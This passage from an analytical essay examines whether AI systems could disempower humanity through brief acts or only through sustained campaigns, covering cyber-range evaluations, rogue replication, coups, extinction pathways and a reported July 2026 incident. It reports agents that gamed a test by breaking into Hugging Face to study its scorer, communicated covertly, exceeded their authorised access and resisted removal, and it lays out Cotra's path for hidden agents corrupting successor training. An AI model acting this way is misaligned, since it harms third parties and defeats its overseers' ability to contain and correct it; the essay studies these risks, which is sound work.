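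An agent can also come across access that nobody meant to give it. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A password left in a public file can save an attacker days of work.

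Fragile systems also shorten an attack. In some, one fault spreads to everything connected to them, as at CrowdStrike. Others have weaknesses that their owners have known about for years and never fixed. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which involved new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools did nothing that a typical criminal couldn't already do, but AI made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, so organisations that neglected basic security had less time to correct their mistakes. The same month, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

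Finally, a person can do the planning. Someone who wants to steal from a bank's customers can pursue that aim for six months, decide what to do after each setback, and give the AI one small job at a time. A model that could manage only one-hour tasks might still complete two hundred of them this way. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes AI carrying out much of an intrusion while people step in only at critical decisions. Those may be the decisions that a model with a short time horizon would get wrong.

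Human planners can also get arrested, fall out with each other or lose their nerve, and most people don't want to cause a catastrophe. Substituting human planning for the AI's own adds a great deal to the danger of misuse, but nothing to the danger from an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. Such an AI would have to rely on access and fragile systems, and do the rest of the work itself.

### An attack with many steps

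Until recently, "the rest of the work" was a serious obstacle, because breaking into a well-protected network takes many steps, and many of them depend on what the attacker learned earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models can carry out such attacks on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

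AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

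Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models received only an objective and had to work out how to reach it. If GPT-6.2 Astra worked three times as fast as a human expert, which is a guess based on how agents perform on other software tasks, its median run contained about 46 hours of expert work, more than a working week.

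Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to make the models refuse such work. Automatic protection software was running on the network, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. Because of a setup error, the models started with access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to work towards. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real employees using it. However, Zorz notes that a human steering the model might have improved its results, which AISI did not measure.

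The lack of defenders matters most here. Zero Energy tested whether a model could keep working for many hours and change its approach when a security measure stopped it, but not what happens when a person notices the intrusion, disconnects a server and changes the passwords. In the terms used at the start, the models showed duration and some adaptation to obstacles, but they faced no opponent who adapted to them.

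An earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular suggests that this gap is important. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed very differently at AISI, and found that they scored 52% and 51% on tasks that test evasion. A greater ability to avoid detection therefore probably does not explain why GPT-6 Astra got through Zero Energy every time while its predecessor always failed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two organisations used different targets, and the extra access and missing protections at AISI could account for much of the difference.

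The perfect scores also come from a single network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, twelve successes in twelve runs would happen less than 5% of the time, so the model is clearly reliable there. Its success rate on another company's network might be much lower, or it might be higher, since many companies have worse security. Better tests may be hard to arrange. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that researchers may be unable to run highly realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly. For example, researchers could not responsibly let a model with no safeguards attack a working hospital to see how its staff cope.

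Even with these reservations, the result suggests that a current model can do the long preparation needed to take control of a network, at least where nobody is watching. Control isn't damage in itself, but someone with an administrator's powers can do a lot of damage in a few minutes, so a model could finish both within a day. The owner of such a network can't count on an attack being too long for an AI to complete.

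### Which harms fit the claim

A brief action is enough to cause an outage or a sudden loss at a single firm, provided the AI already has access to the right system. It can also cause casualties where people have put an AI in control of something that is already dangerous. In these cases a very simple program could do the damage, so a short time horizon offers almost no protection.

Most ways of killing thousands of people need a long project, even though the last step is quick. Causing a general financial collapse probably also takes more than a brief action, unless the markets are already close to one. Attacks on well-protected networks fall in between. They take many steps and a good deal of autonomy, but the best models of late 2026 can complete them in a day or two when no one is actively defending the network.

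When a brief action is enough to cause large damage, other people have nearly always done the slow preparatory work. CrowdStrike spent years persuading companies to install its software, and engineers spent years connecting brokers like Knight to the stock exchanges. An AI that causes damage through systems like these needs very little persistence of its own. If it has to build the means of destruction itself, one-off damage may take the level of planning and persistence that many people associate only with a takeover.

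## Why keeping control for good should require sustained, adaptive action

The other half of the claim, that an AI must keep acting and adapting to hold power for good, rests on four premises. First, people notice that they have lost control, and some of them resist. Second, if an attempt to regain control fails, they can try again. Third, the AI has to defeat every attempt, since one success could end its rule. Fourth, it has to keep itself running, which takes electricity, working chips and the supply chains behind both. If these premises are right, the AI has to act for much longer to hold control than to seize it, and a plan fixed in advance won't be enough, because its opponents will learn from their failures.

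### When people can fight back

People can't always resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three things they need: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way of stopping the system. Any of these can be missing. For example, the bank whose staff had forgotten how to assess loans had no workable way of stopping the system.

An AI that avoided resistance by staying hidden would also need to act and adapt for years, unless nobody was looking. Any audit, new employee or software upgrade could expose it, so it would have to watch for such changes and respond to them.

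The premise that people can try again is fairly safe today, because power is spread across many governments and companies. If one country failed to shut an AI down, another could cut off its electricity. Bales adds that people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that even less capable systems might reduce the AI's advantage. If several powerful AI systems were competing, people could also ally with some of them against the others. Bales thinks these risks might give an AI good reason to trade with humans instead of using force. But the premise fails if the AI's first attack leaves nobody able to try again.

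### Keeping the machines running

AI systems currently depend on people for almost everything physical. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity, because nobody would be left to repair the power stations.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence, which is a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR, wrote in January 2026 that AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. According to *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk, the AI systems would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots to operate them. With these, they could repair what broke, keep the power on and eventually mine their own raw materials even if a plague killed every human.

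Until then, an AI that takes control has to rule the people it depends on. It needs miners, electricians and chip engineers to keep working, and any of them could strike or commit sabotage. Unlike sending a destructive command to a power grid, managing an unwilling workforce of millions lasts for years, and most of the difficulties come from other people's decisions.

### How much power an AI would need

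Bales's conclusion that radical disempowerment requires extreme AI power depends partly on the AI's goals. A stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilisation. If its goal is instead to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, then more control is always useful, and even minor human interference is a threat. Only an AI with an open-ended goal like this has much reason to hold power permanently. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

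Bales suggests that AI systems might have a motive to dominate people only within a middle range of ability, because a weak AI can't control humans and an overwhelmingly strong one has little to gain from their labour or fear from their anger. On this view, an AI that grew beyond the middle range might leave people alone again. But an AI that wanted unlimited resources could ruin people's lives without controlling anyone, by taking the land and energy they need. Bales finds the arguments for these extreme scenarios speculative and is sceptical of takeover overall.

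Extreme power doesn't require extreme intelligence, though. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated with one another. This is consistent with Bales, because such a population would be extremely powerful as a group. But it means the long campaign wouldn't require a single brilliant system.

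### Rogue replication

METR has studied a more modest kind of persistence, which it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control acquire money and computing power, maintain copies of themselves, and defend what they have against people trying to shut them down. Although these agents don't need to control anyone else, they have to keep paying for computers, find new income when a bank freezes an account, and move when a hosting company discovers them. They also have to compete for chips with businesses that can buy them legally.

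The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, treats similar abilities as necessary for loss of control, including copying an AI to new hardware and deterring people who try to regain control. It judges that an AI would probably also have to work autonomously for extended periods. At that time, researchers had seen such persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. The assessment that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" is now dated. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, reports that a METR study begun in February expected rogue deployments (groups of agents running without authorisation) to become substantially more robust within months.

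Replication also weakens the link between a long campaign and a long-lived agent. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of making two new copies before someone deletes it, and a 40% chance of making none. Let x be the chance that the descendants of a single copy eventually die out. That happens if the copy makes no others, or if it makes two and both of their lines die out:

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solution that applies is x = 2/3. A population that starts with ten copies dies out only if all ten lines do, which has a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. It would therefore have about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely, although no individual copy lasts long. In reality the copies would share weaknesses, so one good detection method could remove most of them at once, and the supply of chips would limit their growth. The calculation also covers only whether the copies survive, not whether they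 gain power over anyone.

### Needing one success, and needing all of them

Repetition helps whoever needs to succeed only once. If an attacker makes n attempts, each with a chance p of success, then the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 16%, as estimated earlier for one model on a 20-hour task, ten attempts give about an 82.5% chance of at least one success.

For an AI that has to hold on to power, repetition is a disadvantage. If it has a chance q of surviving each week, then its chance of surviving k weeks is:

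qᵏ

A ruler with a 99% chance of staying in power each week has only about a 35% chance of lasting two years and about a 0.5% chance of lasting ten. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the weekly risk of losing power could be no more than about one in 50,000.

These calculations, which make one-off damage look easy and lasting control look nearly impossible, hold only if every attempt or week is independent and has the same odds. That is rarely true when there is an opponent. A company that has just caught an intruder changes its passwords and watches its network more closely. If each failure halves the attacker's chance on the next attempt, from 16% to 8% to 4% and so on, ten attempts give a 29% chance of success instead of 82.5%, and further attempts add almost nothing. If a plan either works on the target or doesn't, repeating it adds nothing, and the chance stays at 16%.

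Some attackers can avoid this problem by launching all ten attempts at once, before the defender has learned anything, or by learning more from each failure than the defender does.

The same doubts apply to q. An AI that has put down a revolt may know who organised it and which of its own weaknesses they used, so the following week could be safer for it than the last. People resisting the AI would then be like the attacker whose chances halve with each failure, and could keep trying for centuries and still probably never succeed.

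### What if the danger fades?

This possibility is the main objection to the claim that permanent control requires permanent effort. To state it exactly, we need the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance per unit of time that the AI's hold on power ends at time t, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that the AI never loses control is:

exp(−∫h(t) dt)

where the integral runs from the moment of takeover to infinity.

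A constant hazard makes the integral infinite, so the chance of permanent control is zero. It also gives an AI's control a half-life, as in the model Toby Ord proposed for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). At a hazard of 1% a week, the half-life would be about 69 weeks.

If the hazard starts at 1% a week but decays exponentially with a time constant of 50 weeks, it falls to about 0.37% after 50 weeks and 0.14% after 100. Its integral over all time is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, so the AI's chance of never losing control is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. Most of the danger comes early. The AI has about a 65% chance of keeping control through the first two years, and if it does, a 94% chance of keeping it forever.

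A falling hazard produces this result only if it falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard after t weeks is 1% / (1 + t/50) a week, so that it starts at 1%, halves in the first 50 weeks and then declines ever more slowly. The cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the AI has a 30% chance of lasting ten years, a 10% chance of lasting a century and a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years, but no chance of lasting for ever. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites estimates, fitted to leading models' work on tasks, in which the hazard of failure declines but the cumulative hazard also grows without limit.

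We should also expect to be unsure what the hazard is, which makes long survival more likely than the average hazard would suggest. Suppose the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a week. An AI's chance of lasting ten years is then 48%, nearly all of it from the low-hazard case. Calculating from the average hazard, about 0.5% a week, would give only 7%.

### How control could become entrenched

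One reason to think the hazard would fall is that the AI could stop needing people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which humans have leverage only while the AI depends on them. As that dependence ends, the AI's gains from trading with humans shrink to zero. For example, power-station engineers could no longer threaten the AI by striking once it had its own robots to do their work. According to the paper, laws could protect people after their leverage has gone, provided the laws still bind the AI.

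Another reason is that people could come to depend more on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a point at which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking their collapse. People might still be able to switch the AI off but would be less and less willing to. Ajeya Cotra has argued that once every country relied on a fully automated military, AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

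None of this brings an AI regime's risk of losing control to zero. AI systems could turn against each other, or their goals could drift as they built successors. If even a tiny constant risk remained, control would eventually end, but that could take a very long time. With a risk of 1% a century, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years.

So the objection largely succeeds. An AI has to keep acting and adapting only until its position is entrenched, and after that most of the work is maintenance. The difficulty depends on how long entrenchment takes. If an AI seized power today and needed five years to become self-sufficient, at the early end of Cotra's range, a 1% weekly risk of losing power would leave it a 7% chance of getting that far. To have even odds, it would have to keep the average weekly risk below about 0.27%. That is still a long campaign against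 determined opponents, but it could be much shorter if humans had already built the robots and handed over the armies.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of how well current agents can sustain a campaign. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed the events of July 7 to 13 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

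OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They aimed to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

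The intrusion began early on July 11. About 21 hours later, most of the agents stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process at OpenAI probably shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company rebuilt the compromised machines and found no tampering with its public models, but three days after the lockout it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. This was a serious security breach, but the known damage was far below any of the legal thresholds for catastrophe.

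The agents' project could outlast any single agent's run because they passed work on to one another. One agent had started the main message board after concluding that its own task was impossible. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first one passed on its notes. The newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments and became a central coordinator. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

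Stopping the agents didn't always stop the behaviour either. OpenAI investigated an outage on July 5 and 6 and erased an earlier round of unauthorised messages, but by July 8 a new set of agents was communicating again. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra described a further incident from OpenAI's report. On July 19, agents based on a different model found the July message board, built on its contents, and gained control of the group of computers they were running on. They did this so conspicuously that OpenAI's security team quickly shut them down.

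The agents did much worse against human resistance. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the group that its login no longer worked. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned a Hugging Face finding that the agents had built a self-restarting system across 11 machines, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. But the main coordinators had already stopped running by the time Hugging Face responded, so nobody saw how the whole group would have reacted to defenders trying to remove it.

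The details are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Those copies made mistakes, and the same model had taken part in the incident.

### Cotra's path to takeover

Cotra wrote afterwards that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra was judging how far AI behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not estimating the probability of a takeover or predicting one within months.

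In Cotra's scenario, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden group of perhaps a hundred or ten thousand unauthorised and unmonitored copies. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to do this within about six months of the August investigation, unless security improves dramatically. As the company trains better models, the group recruits each one or interferes with its training, and the new models help to conceal and expand the group. Meanwhile the company hands over more of its research and operations to AI, until the group effectively controls both the company and the development of future systems. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, which would allow the AI to seize power by force.

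On this path, most of the sustained adaptive action comes before the takeover, while the group stays hidden and improves. The risk of discovery falls over time because each new model makes the group harder to find. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice, but that it was not obvious the group would be caught if the process took twice as long. If the risk were the same each year, a group with a 60% chance of staying hidden for one year would have only a 36% chance of staying hidden for two. Cotra's doubt makes more sense if most of the risk comes early.

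The path also assumes that agents will start to take humans into account. In July they barely thought about people, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting aspects of the incident, though she suspects it was an accident of the situation. The agents had read that an automatic scorer would check their work, so they tried to fool the scorer. They might have put the same effort into fooling humans if they had read that humans would check it. This is plausible, as the same models can reason well about people in conversation. But unlike a scorer, a security team can become suspicious, call in colleagues or change the rules halfway through, so fooling a scorer for a few days is weak evidence that agents could fool a security team for a year.

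Others think the incident has little to do with autonomy. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented it. On this view, talk of AI intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look more powerful than they are. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and obscures the real issues.

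Khlaaf may well be right that the agents got out because of poor containment. But poor containment doesn't explain how hundreds of them then organised a project over several days, and an agent doesn't need humanlike intentions to do that. The criticism is still relevant to Cotra's path, because if ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents, a hidden group would be much more likely to be discovered at a company that took those precautions.

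Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares such tests to crashing cars after removing the seatbelts and airbags. The comparison partly fits, because OpenAI had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking for the test. Unlike a crash on a test track, however, this test damaged another company. It also put defenders on alert. OpenAI has since slowed its frontier development while it strengthens its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, so the next agents to try something similar should find it harder.

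## Single acts whose effects could be permanent

A brief act by an AI could have permanent effects if something other than the AI kept them in place, such as a disease that spreads on its own or a dictator whom the AI helped into office. Switching the AI off soon afterward would not undo those effects. The argument that lasting disempowerment requires a long campaign assumes that the AI has to defend its own power, so it does not apply to these cases.

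Four acts by an AI might each have permanent effects. The AI could kill everyone, corrupt the AI systems that replace it, help a small group of people seize power, or destroy what the survivors of a disaster would need to recover. In each case it matters what would make the effects last, whether people could ever reverse them, and how brief the act would really be.

### Killing everyone

Extinction is the simplest case because nobody would be left to resist, so the AI wouldn't have to do anything more, or even continue to exist. The hard part is reaching the last few thousand people, who may live on remote islands or have shut themselves away.

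The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of AI extinction risk in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

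A nuclear war would be the briefest of the three, since missiles can cross the world in about half an hour. The team supposed that an AI could somehow launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. Humans live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer concludes that some people would probably survive and could repopulate the planet. A *Lancet* study from October 2026 named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though with a low likelihood, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). This is compatible with Vermeer's conclusion, which allows for a small chance that nobody would survive.

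RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would then have to find and kill the survivors while the infrastructure it runs on was shutting down, according to RAND passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. To do that, it would first need the self-sufficiency that Cotra described. Becoming self-sufficient and killing the survivors would take years, even though releasing the disease might take only minutes.

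Heating the climate came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The gases would keep trapping heat without further action by the AI, and no survivors would be left for it to kill. But making 300 million tonnes in ten years would take 30 factories that each produced a million tonnes a year, and somebody would have to hide them all from international monitoring. Anyone who discovered the scheme in the fourth year could still stop it. The RAND report also says it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

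Across the three scenarios, RAND concluded that an AI would need extinction as a goal, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer's team thought that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Hiding a project for years and then operating through the collapse of society is sustained adaptive action, so the study supports the claim that lasting disempowerment requires such action, at least when it happens through extinction.

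The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, disputed RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that RAND had thought of, which is fair but impossible to test. The group also objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that an AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, "by any means and over any timespan".

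That would make extinction easier, but it would no longer result from a brief act. The Netherlands surrendered quickly, but Germany needed soldiers, police and administrators to hold it for five years, and lost it when the Allies won the war.

### How many survivors it takes

A disaster could end humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Toby Ord counts both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes, and puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next 100 years at very roughly one in six, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Whether a brief attack could have permanent effects therefore depends partly on how well the survivors would cope.

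Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, estimated how likely a collapse would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and the infrastructure survived, very unlikely if 90% died and the climate cooled severely, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people. Her main reason is that survivors could live on leftover food and supplies, perhaps for a year to a decade in the mildest case, while they learned to farm and fish. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

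RAND's hypothetical plague would leave about 800,000 people alive. To reduce that number to 8,000, something would have to kill 99% of the survivors, who would be the hardest people to reach.

Rodriguez supports this with a simple calculation. If n separate groups of survivors each have a chance w of dying out, and their fates are independent, then the chance that all of them die out is:

wⁿ

If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, which is a very pessimistic assumption, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doesn't believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

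The calculation relies heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others', as she acknowledges. A drought in one region does little to a group on another continent, but some dangers could reach everyone. If there is a 10% chance that a single cause, such as a disease that is still spreading, kills every group, then the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. An AI hunting down survivors would be such a cause, which is why RAND's requirement for follow-up matters so much.

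A natural disaster could kill the survivors even if the attacker did not. The RAND report warns that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, even if it were large enough to recover. It could remain vulnerable for a long time, since 8,000 people increasing by 1% a year would need nearly 500 years to reach a million. Rodriguez leaves second catastrophes out of her estimates, so the true risk is higher than they suggest. However, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports her view that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. Rodriguez calls her research a first step, and parts of it rest on popular books and interviews. It still suggests that an attacker who killed 99.99% of people would need luck for the remaining survivors to die out.

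### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, are the strongest candidate for a permanent catastrophe that needs no follow-up. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses only one form for its DNA and one for its proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Most of the 38 scientists had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create such bacteria themselves.

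They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also thought that countermeasures such as new antibiotics would protect only some of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Isolation would be less effective than in an ordinary plague if the bacteria persisted in the environment. The bacteria would keep reproducing and causing harm without further action by the AI or person who released them.

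Adamala and colleagues judged in 2024 that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. In Think Global Health's *Mirror life*, two of the scientists estimate 10 to 30 years. AI may shorten the research, but somebody would still have to do the laboratory work. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and they want it to stay that way. If a laboratory succeeded, it would have done the slow work for anyone who later got hold of the result, much as engineers had done the slow work that preceded Knight Capital's losses.

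This is why the proposed policies focus on prevention. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise American policymakers to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback and to start early on slow measures such as treaties.

But the damage could be irreversible without disempowering anyone. If mirror bacteria destroyed many species and made farming much harder, people might live in a permanently poorer world and still govern it. Releasing the bacteria would cause lasting disempowerment only if it killed everyone or left the survivors unable to recover. Adamala and colleagues take the possibility of human infection very seriously, but they call their analysis necessarily uncertain and don't put a probability on extinction.

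### Corrupting successors

In Cotra's scenario, a hidden group of agents interferes with the training of new models. A single model could also do this once, giving its successor a hidden aim that each later model passed on, long after the company had retired the first. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a human version, in which a chief executive orders AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that executive, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, though Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. The first act of tampering might take only hours, but every later model would have to get past new tests and new staff without revealing the aim, so the models together would need to act and adapt for years. The aim could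 also get lost. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving it, it would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 handovers. Developers who discovered the tampering could go back to an older model or retrain from clean data, provided they still had these and still controlled the training.

### A coup that entrenches itself

People can carry out a coup in a day and then spend decades defending their rule. An AI that helped only on that day could still contribute to lasting disempowerment, because permanent rule by a small group disempowers everyone else.

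Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this obstacle to such a coup by replacing these people with systems that might be loyal to one person. The loyalty could be open, as when a head of state insists that military robots obey presidential commands, or a developer could hide it in the systems before selling them. A small group might also keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to hack other people's robots or secretly build its own forces. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

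Most of these plans need a lot of preparation. Hidden loyalties would have to survive years of development and military testing, and hacking a robot army would work only if a government had already built one. Forethought said in 2025 that the AI it had in mind was far more capable than any then available. AI has become much better at hacking since then, as AISI's tests show, but armies still consist mainly of people.

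A much smaller contribution from an AI could also be decisive. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) argues that a small group doesn't need overwhelming force if it can cause targeted disruption at the right moment. Suppose a faction has two loyal battalions and a plan that depends on the government being unable to communicate for six hours. An AI that caused the outage would need no more autonomy than one-off damage requires. It could stop once the outage ended, because the faction would do everything else.

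At first the faction would also have to keep itself in power, and people could still reverse the coup. Other army units might turn against the faction, foreign governments might intervene, or its leaders might fall out. Later, AI could make the regime much harder to remove. Forethought suggests that the new rulers could replace even their closest allies with AI systems, and that strikes would achieve little once machines did the work. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world, which would also remove the threat of foreign intervention.

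In a 2022 paper on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed argument that such a regime could be permanent. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, would make it technically feasible to preserve a complex set of values almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or longer. A regime could store digital copies of its aims in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. AI systems would interpret the aims and carry them out. If one began to drift from those aims, the others could replace it with a copy of the original. Human institutions cannot preserve their aims this way, because the founders die and their successors want different things.

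Storing information is probably the easy part of keeping a regime in power. Suppose a regime keeps ten archives, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces its losses every January. If the archives fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in a year is 1 in 100 billion billion. The regime is much more likely to end because something affects every archive at once or people defeat the systems that enforce its rules. Finnveden and colleagues address this by assuming that the institution has enough economic and military power to resist any challenge. Their paper is therefore a good argument that a dominant regime could last, but it doesn't show that a faction that had just seized a capital city could become dominant.

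In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case for the importance of this century. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper is much more thorough, but nobody has observed an institution of the kind it describes.

To last forever, a human regime would probably need AI systems that could govern on their own. Every succession is a chance for the regime to fall, so without such systems its hazard rate would probably never shrink fast enough. The rulers would also have to trust those systems. Forethought points out that if the AI systems were only pretending to be loyal, the coup's success might last only until they took power for themselves.

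### Destroying the means of recovery

An AI might instead leave people alive but destroy what they would need to rebuild, such as seeds, tools, technical records, or the factories that make machines for other factories. This appeals to an attacker because the losses can last without any further action.

Survivors can replace what they have lost, often from a single remaining copy. If 20,000 libraries each hold a chemistry textbook and a disaster destroys 99.9% of the copies, 20 are left. To make a loss permanent, an attacker would have to destroy almost everything almost everywhere, which is the same difficulty RAND found with killing people. Digital records are more vulnerable than paper ones because a single computer command could erase many of them. But such a command could not destroy most of what keeps people alive after a collapse, such as seeds, hand tools and people who know how to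 use them.

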